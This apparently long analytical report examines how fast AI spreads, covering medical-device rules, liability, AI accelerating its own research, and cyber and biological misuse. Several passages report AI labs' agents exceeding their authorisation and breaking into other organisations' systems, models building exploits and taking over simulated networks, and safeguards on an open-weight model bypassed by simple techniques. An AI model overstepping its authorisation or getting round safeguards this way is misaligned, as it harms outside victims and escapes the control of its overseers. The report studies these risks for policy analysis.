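Many hospitals don't do one. By August 2025, before this study appeared, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first, four years after the Michigan results. TechTarget reports that hospitals use Epic's prediction tools widely, although nobody had systematically evaluated how they perform in practice. Researchers at Northwell Health found 22 outside validations of these tools from 2018 to August 2025.

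In this case the assurance came years after adoption. Hospitals could use the program without it, and patients bore most of the risk.

### How a medical device gets approved

American law makes developers wait for approval if their software counts as a medical device. That depends largely on what the developer says the software is for. A program sold to find strokes on brain scans is a device, but a chatbot sold for general use is not, even if doctors ask it about strokes. Since 2016, some software that advises doctors has also been exempt if the doctors can check the basis of its advice themselves.

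The FDA then places the device in one of three classes by risk. Nearly all AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the developer to show that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A low- or moderate-risk device with nothing comparable on the market goes through the De Novo process. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials. A 510(k) clearance is weaker assurance than it sounds, because the developer rarely has to show that patients do better with the device.

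Updates are also difficult, because a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new application. A developer might therefore leave a known weakness in place to avoid the wait. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve some changes in advance. The developer submits a plan that describes the intended changes, how it will test each one, and what results the new version must achieve. For example, it might plan to retrain a scan reader on images from new scanners and release it only if it finds at least as many tumours as before. If the FDA approves the plan, the developer can make those changes without applying again.

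These plans suit a product with one narrow task and a clear measure of success. It is much harder to write such a plan for a general-purpose model, because its developer can't list in advance everything a new version will do differently.

Approval has not stopped AI from reaching the market in radiology. By July 2025 the FDA's public list had more than 1,200 AI devices, about three quarters of them for radiology. Use has spread less evenly. In a 2020 survey by the American College of Radiology, about 30% of radiologists said they used AI. The share is surely higher now, but a cleared product isn't necessarily in daily use. A hospital still has to pay for the software, connect it to its systems and test it on its own patients.

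Even where AI reads scans well, hospitals have kept their radiologists. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, cites projections that the profession will grow for decades. He doubts that anyone has identified an ability that radiologists have and AI lacks, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. Hospitals need radiologists for the other work that Jones pointed to, and may also want a doctor to take responsibility for each diagnosis. If they do, better software alone would not replace the doctor.

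The European Union's AI Act will impose its own duties on high-risk uses, including risk management, documentation and human oversight. Most were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules. The amendment gave companies more time before they must test these systems, but did not make the testing easier.

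### Economic gates and enforced gates

When an ordinary input is missing, adopters wait because going ahead would lose them money. Digital Realty can't earn anything from a data centre without electricity, so no rule is needed to stop it from opening one. But an AI system that lacks assurance may still work well on most days and make money, so the adopter waits only if law, liability or professional norms make it wait.

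Suppose a company could earn $1 million a year from an AI system that has a 1% chance each year of causing $300 million of harm to other people. The average harm is $3 million a year, so the system does more damage than it is worth. Whether the company uses it anyway depends on who pays for the harm.

| Situation | Company's average gain per year | Does it deploy? |
|---|---|---|
| It has no electricity to run the system | none | No |
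| It never has to pay for the harm | $1 million | Yes |
| It has to pay for all the harm | −$2 million | No |
| It is liable for all the harm but has only $20 million | $0.8 million | Yes |
| It has to insure against all the harm | −$2 million or worse | No |

Liability also gives the company a reason to produce evidence. Suppose testing could show that the real chance of disaster was 0.1%. If the company had to pay for all the harm, it would then expect to gain $700,000 a year by deploying, so it would pay for the tests. Without liability, it would earn $1 million whether or not it tested, so the tests would be worth nothing to it.

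The fourth row shows the main weakness of liability. A small company can't lose more than it has, so the threat of a $300 million claim deters it little more than the threat of a $20 million one. Compulsory insurance solves this if an insurer will sell the policy. The insurer then has a reason to look for evidence. Unlike a regulator making a yes-or-no decision, it can charge a high price while a system's record is short and lower it as good results come in. Waymo is working with the insurer Allianz Partners on insurance, claims and safety research before its planned launches in London and Munich.

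Courts must also be able to work out who caused the harm. A pedestrian hit by a car usually sues the driver. If nobody was driving, the pedestrian has to sue the company that runs the car or the one that made it, and may have to show that the software was defective. A revised EU directive, which applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, makes this easier by explicitly treating software as a product. Kalra and Paddock suggested that developers, insurers, governments and consumers share the liability during early trials.

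Harm is easy to notice when a car hits someone, but much harder when a program fails to warn about sepsis, because some of the patients it misses would have died anyway. Liability therefore restrains deployment less in hospitals than on roads, even if the law is equally strict in both. It also does little to restrain people who intend harm, or a developer that uses an unreleased model only on its own premises.

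### Doctors who use chatbots anyway

One objection to Narayanan and Kapoor is that people in safety-critical jobs don't wait for approved products and use general chatbots instead. Charlotte Blease and colleagues surveyed 1,006 British GPs in early 2024, little more than a year after ChatGPT came out, and found that 20% had used such tools in their clinical work. Of those who said what they used them for, 28% had asked for possible diagnoses, which no regulator had approved these chatbots to provide.

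The objection is partly right. Medicine is one of the most heavily regulated professions, yet a fifth of these doctors had adopted the technology almost immediately. Approval rules did not stop them, because those rules cover the uses for which a developer sells a product, and doctors may consult whatever they like. The survey is from early 2024, and use has very probably grown since.

But only about one GP in twenty in the survey had asked a chatbot for possible diagnoses, and a doctor who did so still made the decision and remained responsible for it. Doctors had bypassed the rules on selling diagnostic software, but the rules on who may treat patients still applied, so a chatbot couldn't prescribe a drug or order a scan.

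Driverless cars have no equivalent shortcut. Police can easily spot a car with nobody at the wheel, and a state can withdraw a company's permit. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of slow diffusion is therefore more convincing for systems that act on their own in public than for systems that advise a professional in private. Programs that act inside an organisation, such as one that adjusts a hospital patient's medicines, fall between the two, and the organisation's own rules matter most for them.

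Narayanan and Kapoor have since kept their forecast of slow change and clarified some of its conditions. In his slides, Narayanan still lists safety among the speed limits on AI and expects the effects to unfold over decades. He also says governments must balance the risk of hasty adoption against that of runaway bureaucracy, which makes slow diffusion partly a choice. In November 2025, he and Kapoor published a list of points of agreement with several of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid change. Both groups held that AI should not be given control of critical systems, and that much stronger AI, if it arrived soon, would not be a normal technology.

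*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) grants that safety-critical organisations adopt slowly but still rejects the essay's conclusion. It argues that the slowness comes from the organisations rather than from AI, so a slow start doesn't show how large the eventual change will be. This is a fair objection, though it doesn't contradict the forecast of a slow start. The paper also notes that for some years a person and a chess program together could beat the program alone, until the person had nothing left to add. If doctors reached the same point, a rule that required them to approve every decision would cause delay without making patients safer. Narayanan thinks most work is not like chess. A hospital could test whether doctors still improve on the program by comparing its decisions with those of a doctor and the program together, but this would require outcome records that few hospitals keep.

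Informal use makes such records less likely. Waymo has to report its crashes and also publishes how far its cars have driven, so every mile adds to the evidence. When a GP asks a chatbot about a rash, nobody records the question, the answer or what happened to the patient. Doctors may already have consulted chatbots about far more than 30,000 patients, but nobody counted the cases or the mistakes, so a hospital deciding whether to approve a chatbot would have to gather evidence from scratch.

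## Whether advanced AI can supply the missing inputs itself

People had to redesign factories for electric motors and rewrite directories for telephone exchanges, because the technologies couldn't do this work. Advanced AI can write software, sort records and draft applications, so it may be able to produce many of its own complementary inputs. If it can, the long delays before electricity and computing paid off are a poor guide to how soon AI will pay off.

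### What faster thinking leaves undone

The insurer that wanted AI to settle claims needed 24 months when its staff worked on the software, records and training at the same time and then applied for approval. This table divides each stage into work that AI could do and waiting that it couldn't shorten. The numbers are again invented.

| Stage | Months of thinking and writing | Months of waiting | Reason for the wait |
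|---|---|---|---|
| Write the software | 8 | 2 | Trial run on real claims |
| Put old records in order | 10 | 4 | Customers' consent |
| Train the staff | 2 | 4 | Practice alongside normal work |
| Get the regulator's approval | 2 | 8 | The regulator's review |

AI that did the thinking and writing ten times faster would cut the project to about 13 months, and doing them instantly would cut it only to 12.

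The evidence that AI can supply some of the missing inputs is strongest for software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude made over 800 fixes in April that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. However, Anthropic chose the example and had the advantage of working on its own systems. An insurer, for example, would still have to test new software on real claims before relying on it.

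AI can also prepare data, as OpenAI's coding agent does when it writes explanations of the company's tables. But it can't consent on a customer's behalf to a new use of her records or recover a fact that nobody wrote down. Staff training should take less time if employees can ask an AI system questions as they work, though they still need practice.

Redesigning the work is harder to hand over to AI. AI might need only an afternoon to propose a new way of handling claims, but if the proposal would abolish a manager's department, that manager will probably have a say in whether the company adopts it.

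A regulator also has to study each application for approval, and the law may require a public consultation or a trial with patients. Submitting more text can cause delay, as the extra filings for the Wisconsin transmission line did. Regulators could use AI to read applications, but someone would have to decide how far they may rely on it. After regulators approve a power line, a crew still has to build it.

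### Amodei's limits on the returns to intelligence

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed talking about the marginal returns to intelligence, as economists do for labour and capital, meaning how much a little more of it adds to output. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), he illustrates the limits of adding intelligence with an air force that has run out of planes and gains little by hiring more pilots.

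*Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive summary of the essay, lists his five limiting factors. The examples here are from AI's deployment:

- The outside world has its own speed. A hospital must wait to learn which patients develop sepsis.
- Some problems need data that doesn't exist yet, such as the results of lawsuits over this year's insurance claims.
- Some systems are too complex to predict well, however clever the forecaster.
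- People may object, or the law may require their involvement. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.
- Physical laws set limits that no amount of intelligence can remove.

Amodei rejected the idea that superhuman AI would transform everything at once. But he thought it equally implausible that data and social factors would leave it with little effect, according to the excerpt at Brothers Judd. He expected AI's effect to vary by field. In biology, he predicted that AI could make discoveries at least ten times faster and deliver 50–100 years of progress in 5–10 years, as quoted by AI for Less Suffering.

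That forecast is easier to believe for the number of discoveries than for the time each one takes. If experiments and trials take up half the time needed to develop a medicine, doing all the thinking instantly would only halve the total. Scientists could still make ten times as many discoveries a year by running ten times as many projects at once, but they would need enough laboratories, money and volunteers.

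Amodei also expected AI to help build better AI, though he thought these limits would make the effect smaller than people might imagine. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that by September 2026 he was calling for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. His appeal concerned the pace of AI development, which can change greatly without hospitals or insurers adopting AI any sooner.

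### A model of AI that improves AI

AI research needs fewer outside inputs than almost any other work. AI developers already keep their records on computers, employ people who know how to use AI, and can test many ideas within hours. If AI can supply the missing inputs itself, it should do so first in AI research.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) modelled the conditions under which progress in AI would keep speeding up without more researchers, chips or other outside inputs, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Their model follows algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a developer needs half as much computing to train a model of a given ability.

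Better algorithms affect the search for further improvements through two feedback loops. In the direct loop, existing algorithms make the next ones easier to find, or harder if researchers have already used up the easy ideas. In the core loop, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps find better algorithms. Acceleration sustains itself if:

direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on discovery) > 1

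Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Suppose the left side adds up to 0.9. When algorithms become twice as efficient, researchers make improvements 1.87 times as fast (2^0.9), but because efficiency has doubled, its percentage growth rate falls by 7%. If the left side adds up to 1.2, they make improvements 2.3 times as fast, and the growth rate rises by 15%.

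Automating all AI research would not be enough to meet this condition. Progress would still slow if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than AI's ability to find them.

### What can weaken the loop

The core loop can weaken if AI does only part of the research and people do the rest. Choosing which problems are worth studying still depends mostly on people. Anthropic tested this kind of judgement on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Claude's proposed next step beat the researcher's 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. This is a real improvement, but Anthropic deliberately picked moments when people had done badly, and another copy of Claude judged the proposals.

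Even when AI does the whole task, it may run out of easy improvements. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. In a single run, the agents made cheap gains at first but levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and their returns diminished much more slowly. Agents can do much better where more easy improvements remain. In Anthropic's test of speeding up training code, the average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026.

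Experiments also need computing capacity. About 90% of the computing that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to work other than final training runs. If AI proposes ten times as many experiments and the company has the same number of chips, most of them have to wait. Economists' estimates of how easily labour can replace computing in AI research are inconclusive. Some new algorithms may also work well only in very large training runs, so a company short of chips couldn't benefit from them.

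A shortage of good data could also weaken the loop. Algorithms might improve quickly while models still lack examples of the work people want them to do. AI can help build training exercises for programming, where a computer can check the answer, but this is harder for work whose results appear years later.

Weak links can exist within the algorithms too. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computing, and AI improves only one of them. However efficient that process becomes, training will still need at least half as much computing as before. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI can help with the remaining part.

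Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as improving algorithms, from broad ones that matter across the economy. The core loop of AI improving AI requires only the narrow ones. AI could therefore speed up its own research, mathematics and much programming without becoming much better at running a claims department. They think this is more likely in the near term than acceleration in every area.

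### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's strength using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. They assume that 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient, because both have roughly tripled each year. Making algorithms 15% more efficient adds about one point to a model's score. Each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15% to produce another.

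One estimate is that each extra point in a model's score makes engineers about 9% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated that a newer model made them four times as productive, and growth of 9% per point over 16 points gives roughly that gain. At 9%, one extra point leads to a little over half a point more, then about a third of a point, and later gains shrink toward zero.

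Even 9% is probably too high. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an outside researcher guessed that the speed-up was closer to 1.55 times, which would imply less than 3% per point. Researchers' time is also only one input, so making researchers four times as fast doesn't make the whole research programme four times as productive.

The 15% threshold is also uncertain. It assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate of ten times. At that rate and with the same growth in research effort, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and a fourfold speed-up would already pass it. However, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, each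 unit of effort is achieving less and the threshold should be higher.

They conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but appear to be strengthening. The claim that they are strengthening is better supported, since AI is becoming more useful in research by several measures. The claim that they are still too weak depends on a staff survey and a threshold that could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

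### What AI developers measure

Anthropic reported in September that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic grouped about 15,000 tasks from its work records into categories. Claude investigated how much of the work AI did in each category, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings, so a mistake shared by both models could affect the result. The 26% figure also measures who does the work, which can change a lot without research going much faster.

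Anthropic estimated the change in pace at 1.7 times in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and published its own estimate on 5 November. It found that scores on Anthropic's benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8). METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

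CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR thought AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training computing was not the cause. If the near-doubling and the 80% estimate are both right, progress without AI's contribution would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before. This doesn't contradict Cunningham and colleagues, because research can become nearly twice as fast without the acceleration sustaining itself.

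METR's review is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development, but outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers go faster. The index also covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate improvement in other work. METR is also not fully independent of the earlier model, since Cunningham works there and METR supported his paper.

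METR saw no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks to Anthropic's progress over the next year, though it had little confidence in this conclusion. In informal polls, some employees thought the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence.

OpenAI's figures show more clearly which tasks still need people. In September it reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, according to Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*. Its November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, instead estimates how often agents succeed on their own:

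| Research task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| 2–4 hours of human work | 23% in March, 46% in October |
| 4–8 hours of human work | 13% in March, 35% in October |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for running finished models | 25% |

The gains are large, but some may come from researchers getting better at choosing tasks that agents can do. Researchers still attributed most of the central ideas behind OpenAI's recent models to people.

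OpenAI asked its researchers what share of their team's staff they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and separately what share of its computing capacity. The median answers were 40% of staff and 30% of computing capacity, which suggests that computing is the scarcer input.

OpenAI's overall progress has changed much less than its use of agents. Researchers' use of agents grew 11-fold between May and October. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of the capabilities index had risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the industry since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about 17% higher. The newest agents may not have had time to affect the models in the index, and the two rates cover different periods and developers.

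Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies, and even METR had to rely on what Anthropic chose to provide. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET at Georgetown University, calls such voluntary releases patchy. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose more regular measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital. A series of such figures would be more useful than occasional staff polls.

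### What would show faster diffusion elsewhere

Even a doubling of the pace at Anthropic would be weak evidence that AI is speeding up diffusion in hospitals or insurance, where records are older, rules are more numerous and feedback is slower. In a survey of over 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Most of that period came before capable agents, so the survey is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

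The most direct test would compare how long similar organisations take to go from buying an AI system to using it routinely, with and without help from an AI agent. For example, researchers could give some hospitals an agent to prepare records and connect software, and leave others to do this work in the usual way. Comparing hospitals that started in 2024 with those that started in 2026 would be less convincing, because later adopters can learn from earlier ones.

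If AI is supplying its own complements, preparation time should shrink while waiting time stays about the same. In the insurer's case, waiting would rise from half of the 24-month project to about 90% of the 13-month one. If both shrank, AI might also be helping people find ways to shorten the wait, such as trials that need fewer patients. If neither did, the time agents saved probably went into checking their work or sorting out disagreements between departments.

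Differences between countries offer another way to test whether AI can supply the missing inputs. Anthropic data published in September 2025 showed that people in Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as expected from the country's working-age population, while people in India used it 0.27 times as much as expected. If AI can replace scarce consultants, trainers and programmers, poorer countries should gain the most, and the gap should narrow. The gap might also narrow because Claude became cheaper or better in local languages, so researchers would need to look at how organisations were using it.

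Counting what AI produces is less informative, as the small rise in software releases has shown. In the first weeks of Glasswing, an Anthropic security project, an AI model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities, and the bottleneck moved from finding flaws to fixing them. The time between discovering a flaw and repairing it on the computers people use would be a better measure of progress there than the number of flaws found.

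## Harmful and internal uses that need few other inputs

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones argues that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks. A bank needs every essential step to work before it can profit from AI, but a criminal can harm the bank by breaking any one of them. Jones gives the example of someone who uses AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

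### One component out of twenty

Suppose a payment company depends on 20 pieces of software, and an attacker has a 2% chance of breaking into each. The chance of breaking into at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Now suppose AI helps either the attacker or the company with a single component.

| Change | Attacker's chance of getting in |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| The company makes one component impossible to break into | 32% |
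| The attacker's chance against one component rises to 50% | 66% |

The same narrow improvement hardly helps the company but doubles the attacker's chance of breaking in. To bring that chance down to 10%, the company would have to make all 20 components almost four times as hard to break into.

The calculation assumes that one break is enough to do harm. If the company put a second barrier behind every component, also with a 2% chance of failing, the attacker's overall chance would fall from 33% to 0.8%. Raising the chance of breaking one outer barrier to 50% would then increase the overall chance only to just under 2%. These figures hold only if the barriers fail independently. If both barriers run the same flawed software, an attacker who finds the flaw could get through both.

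Attackers can also have weak links. The UK AI Security Institute's analysis *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* includes a test in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take over a simulated company network. An attacker who succeeded at each step 95% of the time would complete all 32 only 19% of the time.

Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, took over this network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that a later version succeeded in 6 of 10. If every step were equally hard, the success rate per step would have risen only from about 96% to 98%. A long chain of steps therefore protects a network well against an unreliable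 attacker, but that protection can disappear quickly as models improve.

Ten attempts are a small sample, and the simulation had no defenders watching for intruders. Defenders make a big difference to the value of trying again. An attacker with a 30% chance of success on each attempt has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts, but on a real network the first failure might alert the security team.

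### What a cyberattack needs

An attacker who uses AI doesn't need customers, tidy records or a regulator's approval. The scarce input used to be expertise, because programmers had to study software for weeks to turn a flaw into an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* describes this bottleneck as largely gone. The AI model Mythos Preview built eight working exploits by itself when given 18 recent security fixes for the Firefox web browser.

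A fix can help an attacker because it shows where the flaw was. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before they reach users, and security researchers call this interval the patch gap. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai that anyone can download and run, could exploit that gap. The model built a web page that could read a file from the computer of anyone who visited it with Firefox. The attack worked on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026 and cost about $1,000 in computing per version.

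That price excludes more than $100,000 they had already spent on research and a realistic test environment. They also spent around $100,000 trying and failing to attack Google's Chrome browser. To attack the latest Firefox versions, they needed a second flaw that nobody had published, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after they reported it. The experiment is good evidence that attacks are cheap once someone has worked out a method, but it doesn't show that a beginner with $1,000 could start from nothing. A criminal group could spread the initial cost over many victims.

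An exploit is also only part of an attack. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, points out that the attacker would still have to get Firefox users to visit the page. A few weeks earlier, he had argued that publicly releasing a model like Mythos in April would have caused more incidents but no disaster. By then, GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month with little visible effect.

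Attacks reported in October tested that view. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84* describes a Reuters report that a criminal's AI agents had broken into more than 100 companies, and a Microsoft announcement about a hacker who had used an AI tool to attack hundreds of organisations. Lambert mostly kept to his position but wrote that he was nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for what was coming. The evidence so far fits his prediction of an acceleration better than predictions of collapse. But only a few months have passed, and victims may discover some thefts much later.

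### Biological misuse also needs laboratory skill

Making a dangerous virus requires equipment, materials and laboratory skill as well as information. The best test of how far AI can make up for inexperience is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. About half could use the leading AI models and the internet, while the rest had only the internet. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy.

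| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. But among the 128 people who attended almost every session, those with AI were significantly better at growing cells. People with AI also tended to get further through the work even when they didn't finish. Combining the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

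The participants' ratings may help explain why the effect was small. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because people learn to handle cells by watching someone do it. In the DNA task, the models often gave the wrong sequences or materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice.

The trial is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is stronger evidence that these models did not transform what beginners could do in eight weeks.

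The trial provides much less evidence about later models. Participants had GPT-5, one of the newest models in the trial, for only the last two weeks. Models have improved since, and people have had more practice with them. A trained biologist could also get more from the same model by recognising its mistakes. On the other hand, the models in the trial had their safety filters turned off, and the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Participants also did the tasks separately and never had to combine them into a complete project.

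Materials and practical skill could become the bottleneck if AI does remove the shortage of knowledge. Authorities can control some of these. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan propose stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders and better tracking of dangerous materials, which would hinder attackers whether or not they used AI. Kapoor and Narayanan compare this with nuclear weapons, which governments have controlled partly because enriched uranium is so hard to get. Cyberattacks don't require any comparable material.

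### Developers' use of their own models

An AI developer already has the computing power, records and staff it needs to use a new model in its own work. It doesn't have to turn the model into a product or find a buyer, and rules on selling medical devices, for example, don't apply to this internal use.

Developers can use a model extensively before outsiders have any access. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it had already spent several weeks using the model to find thousands of unknown software flaws, according to the announcement quoted in thezvi's *Claude Mythos #2*. That work was defensive, but a developer could apply the same model to any other task just as quickly. Estimates of how long society has to prepare may therefore start too late if they count from a model's public release.

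A company that buys an AI agent usually has some reason to check it before giving it access to important systems. When a developer uses its own agent, the people who decide whether to trust it work for the company that built it and may be in a hurry to use it for research. In several incidents in 2026, AI laboratories' agents exceeded their authorisation and broke into other organisations' computers. The victims had not adopted those agents, so adopting AI slowly would not have protected them.

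Internal use still has limits, because agents compete with training and customers for computing capacity, and the developer may have to pay for damage the agents cause. But outsiders can't easily see how the developer uses its agents, so they may learn of a problem only after it has reached someone else's network.

### Whether defenders can keep up

Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of Jones's argument. They predict slow effects on jobs because organisations take time to adopt AI, and they agree that an attacker doesn't have to go through this process. But they argue that society can build resilience by spreading defences widely, so that it doesn't depend on keeping AI away from every attacker. They would give schools, hospitals and power grids AI tools to test their own security, and pay experts to report flaws in more kinds of software.

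Kapoor and Narayanan have a reasonable precedent. For years, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale that people can't match, and anyone can download many of them. Defenders benefited because they could examine their own systems more closely than outsiders could. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that such transitions can be painful, recalling that 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites in the internet's early years.

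How well this works with AI depends partly on who has to install each repair. Mozilla can repair Firefox once and send the update to 200 million users, most of whom have to do little or nothing. A hospital that runs its own servers has to find which ones contain the flaw, test the update with its other software and wait until it can safely restart them. AI that writes the repair faster doesn't shorten these steps. Daniel Bechenea, a security manager quoted in ITPro's *Why patching velocity matters as Claude Mythos supercharges vulnerability discovery*, makes the same point about software makers in general. His employer sells security testing, but the argument doesn't depend on its products.

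Suppose a hospital needs two days to test an update that fixes a security flaw and can restart its servers only once a month. After testing, it waits 15 days on average for the next restart, so the flaw stays open for about 17 days after the update comes out. If AI cut the testing to an hour, the flaw would still be open for about 15 days. In the Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 needed at most two days to build an exploit.

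In October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, had to repair two serious flaws that security researchers had found using AI. They gave website owners 18 hours' notice so that they could prepare, but details leaked more than 12 hours before the repair was due. Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* reports that governments advised organisations to disconnect affected systems, and that several European government websites went offline. Sundararajan's *Black October* reports that volunteers did much of the repair work and that the first repair didn't cover older versions of PHP.

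Going offline kept out users as well as attackers. A shop might accept that for a day, but a hospital could find it almost as harmful as an attack. Defenders also face more flaws at once. The number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities doubled between January and July 2026, according to Google research described in IT Brew's *How cybersecurity pros can handle a tide of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*. An expert quoted in the article says security teams "will not and cannot get to everything" and should start with the flaws that attackers are already using.

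AI can help with some of this work. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. But Hugging Face is an AI company with skilled engineers, so its experience is weak evidence about what a school could do.

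Kapoor and Narayanan's proposal therefore faces many of the obstacles that they expect to slow AI's benefits. Resilience needs money, staff and cooperation from thousands of organisations, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments have done little to provide them. Their proposal is most convincing where one supplier can protect everyone, as a browser's developer can, and least convincing for the hospitals and small public agencies they worry about.

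Defences may be underfunded because those who create the risks don't bear all of them. In slides from February 2026, Jones makes this point about AI laboratories and says it would be easy to justify spending $100 billion, a third of 1% of US GDP, on AI safety. He starts from a common estimate that Americans would pay $100,000 each to avoid a 1% risk of death. The $100 billion figure covers catastrophic risks in general and doesn't account for how well the spending would work, so it supports more spending overall better than it supports funding any particular defence.

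### Delays imposed on purpose

If defenders need time, developers can try to provide it by limiting access to their models. Through its Glasswing project, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to a group of large companies and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic expected many other companies to build similar models within 6–12 months, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*.

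Z.ai released GLM-5.3 less than five months after the April announcement. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), researchers at Anthropic, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model too can build complete exploits by itself, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a reason to stress such weaknesses. But Ament and colleagues, who work for neither company, met no refusals when they used the model to attack Firefox.

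Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind in cyberattacks vary with the test:

| Test | Open-weight model | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber tests | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

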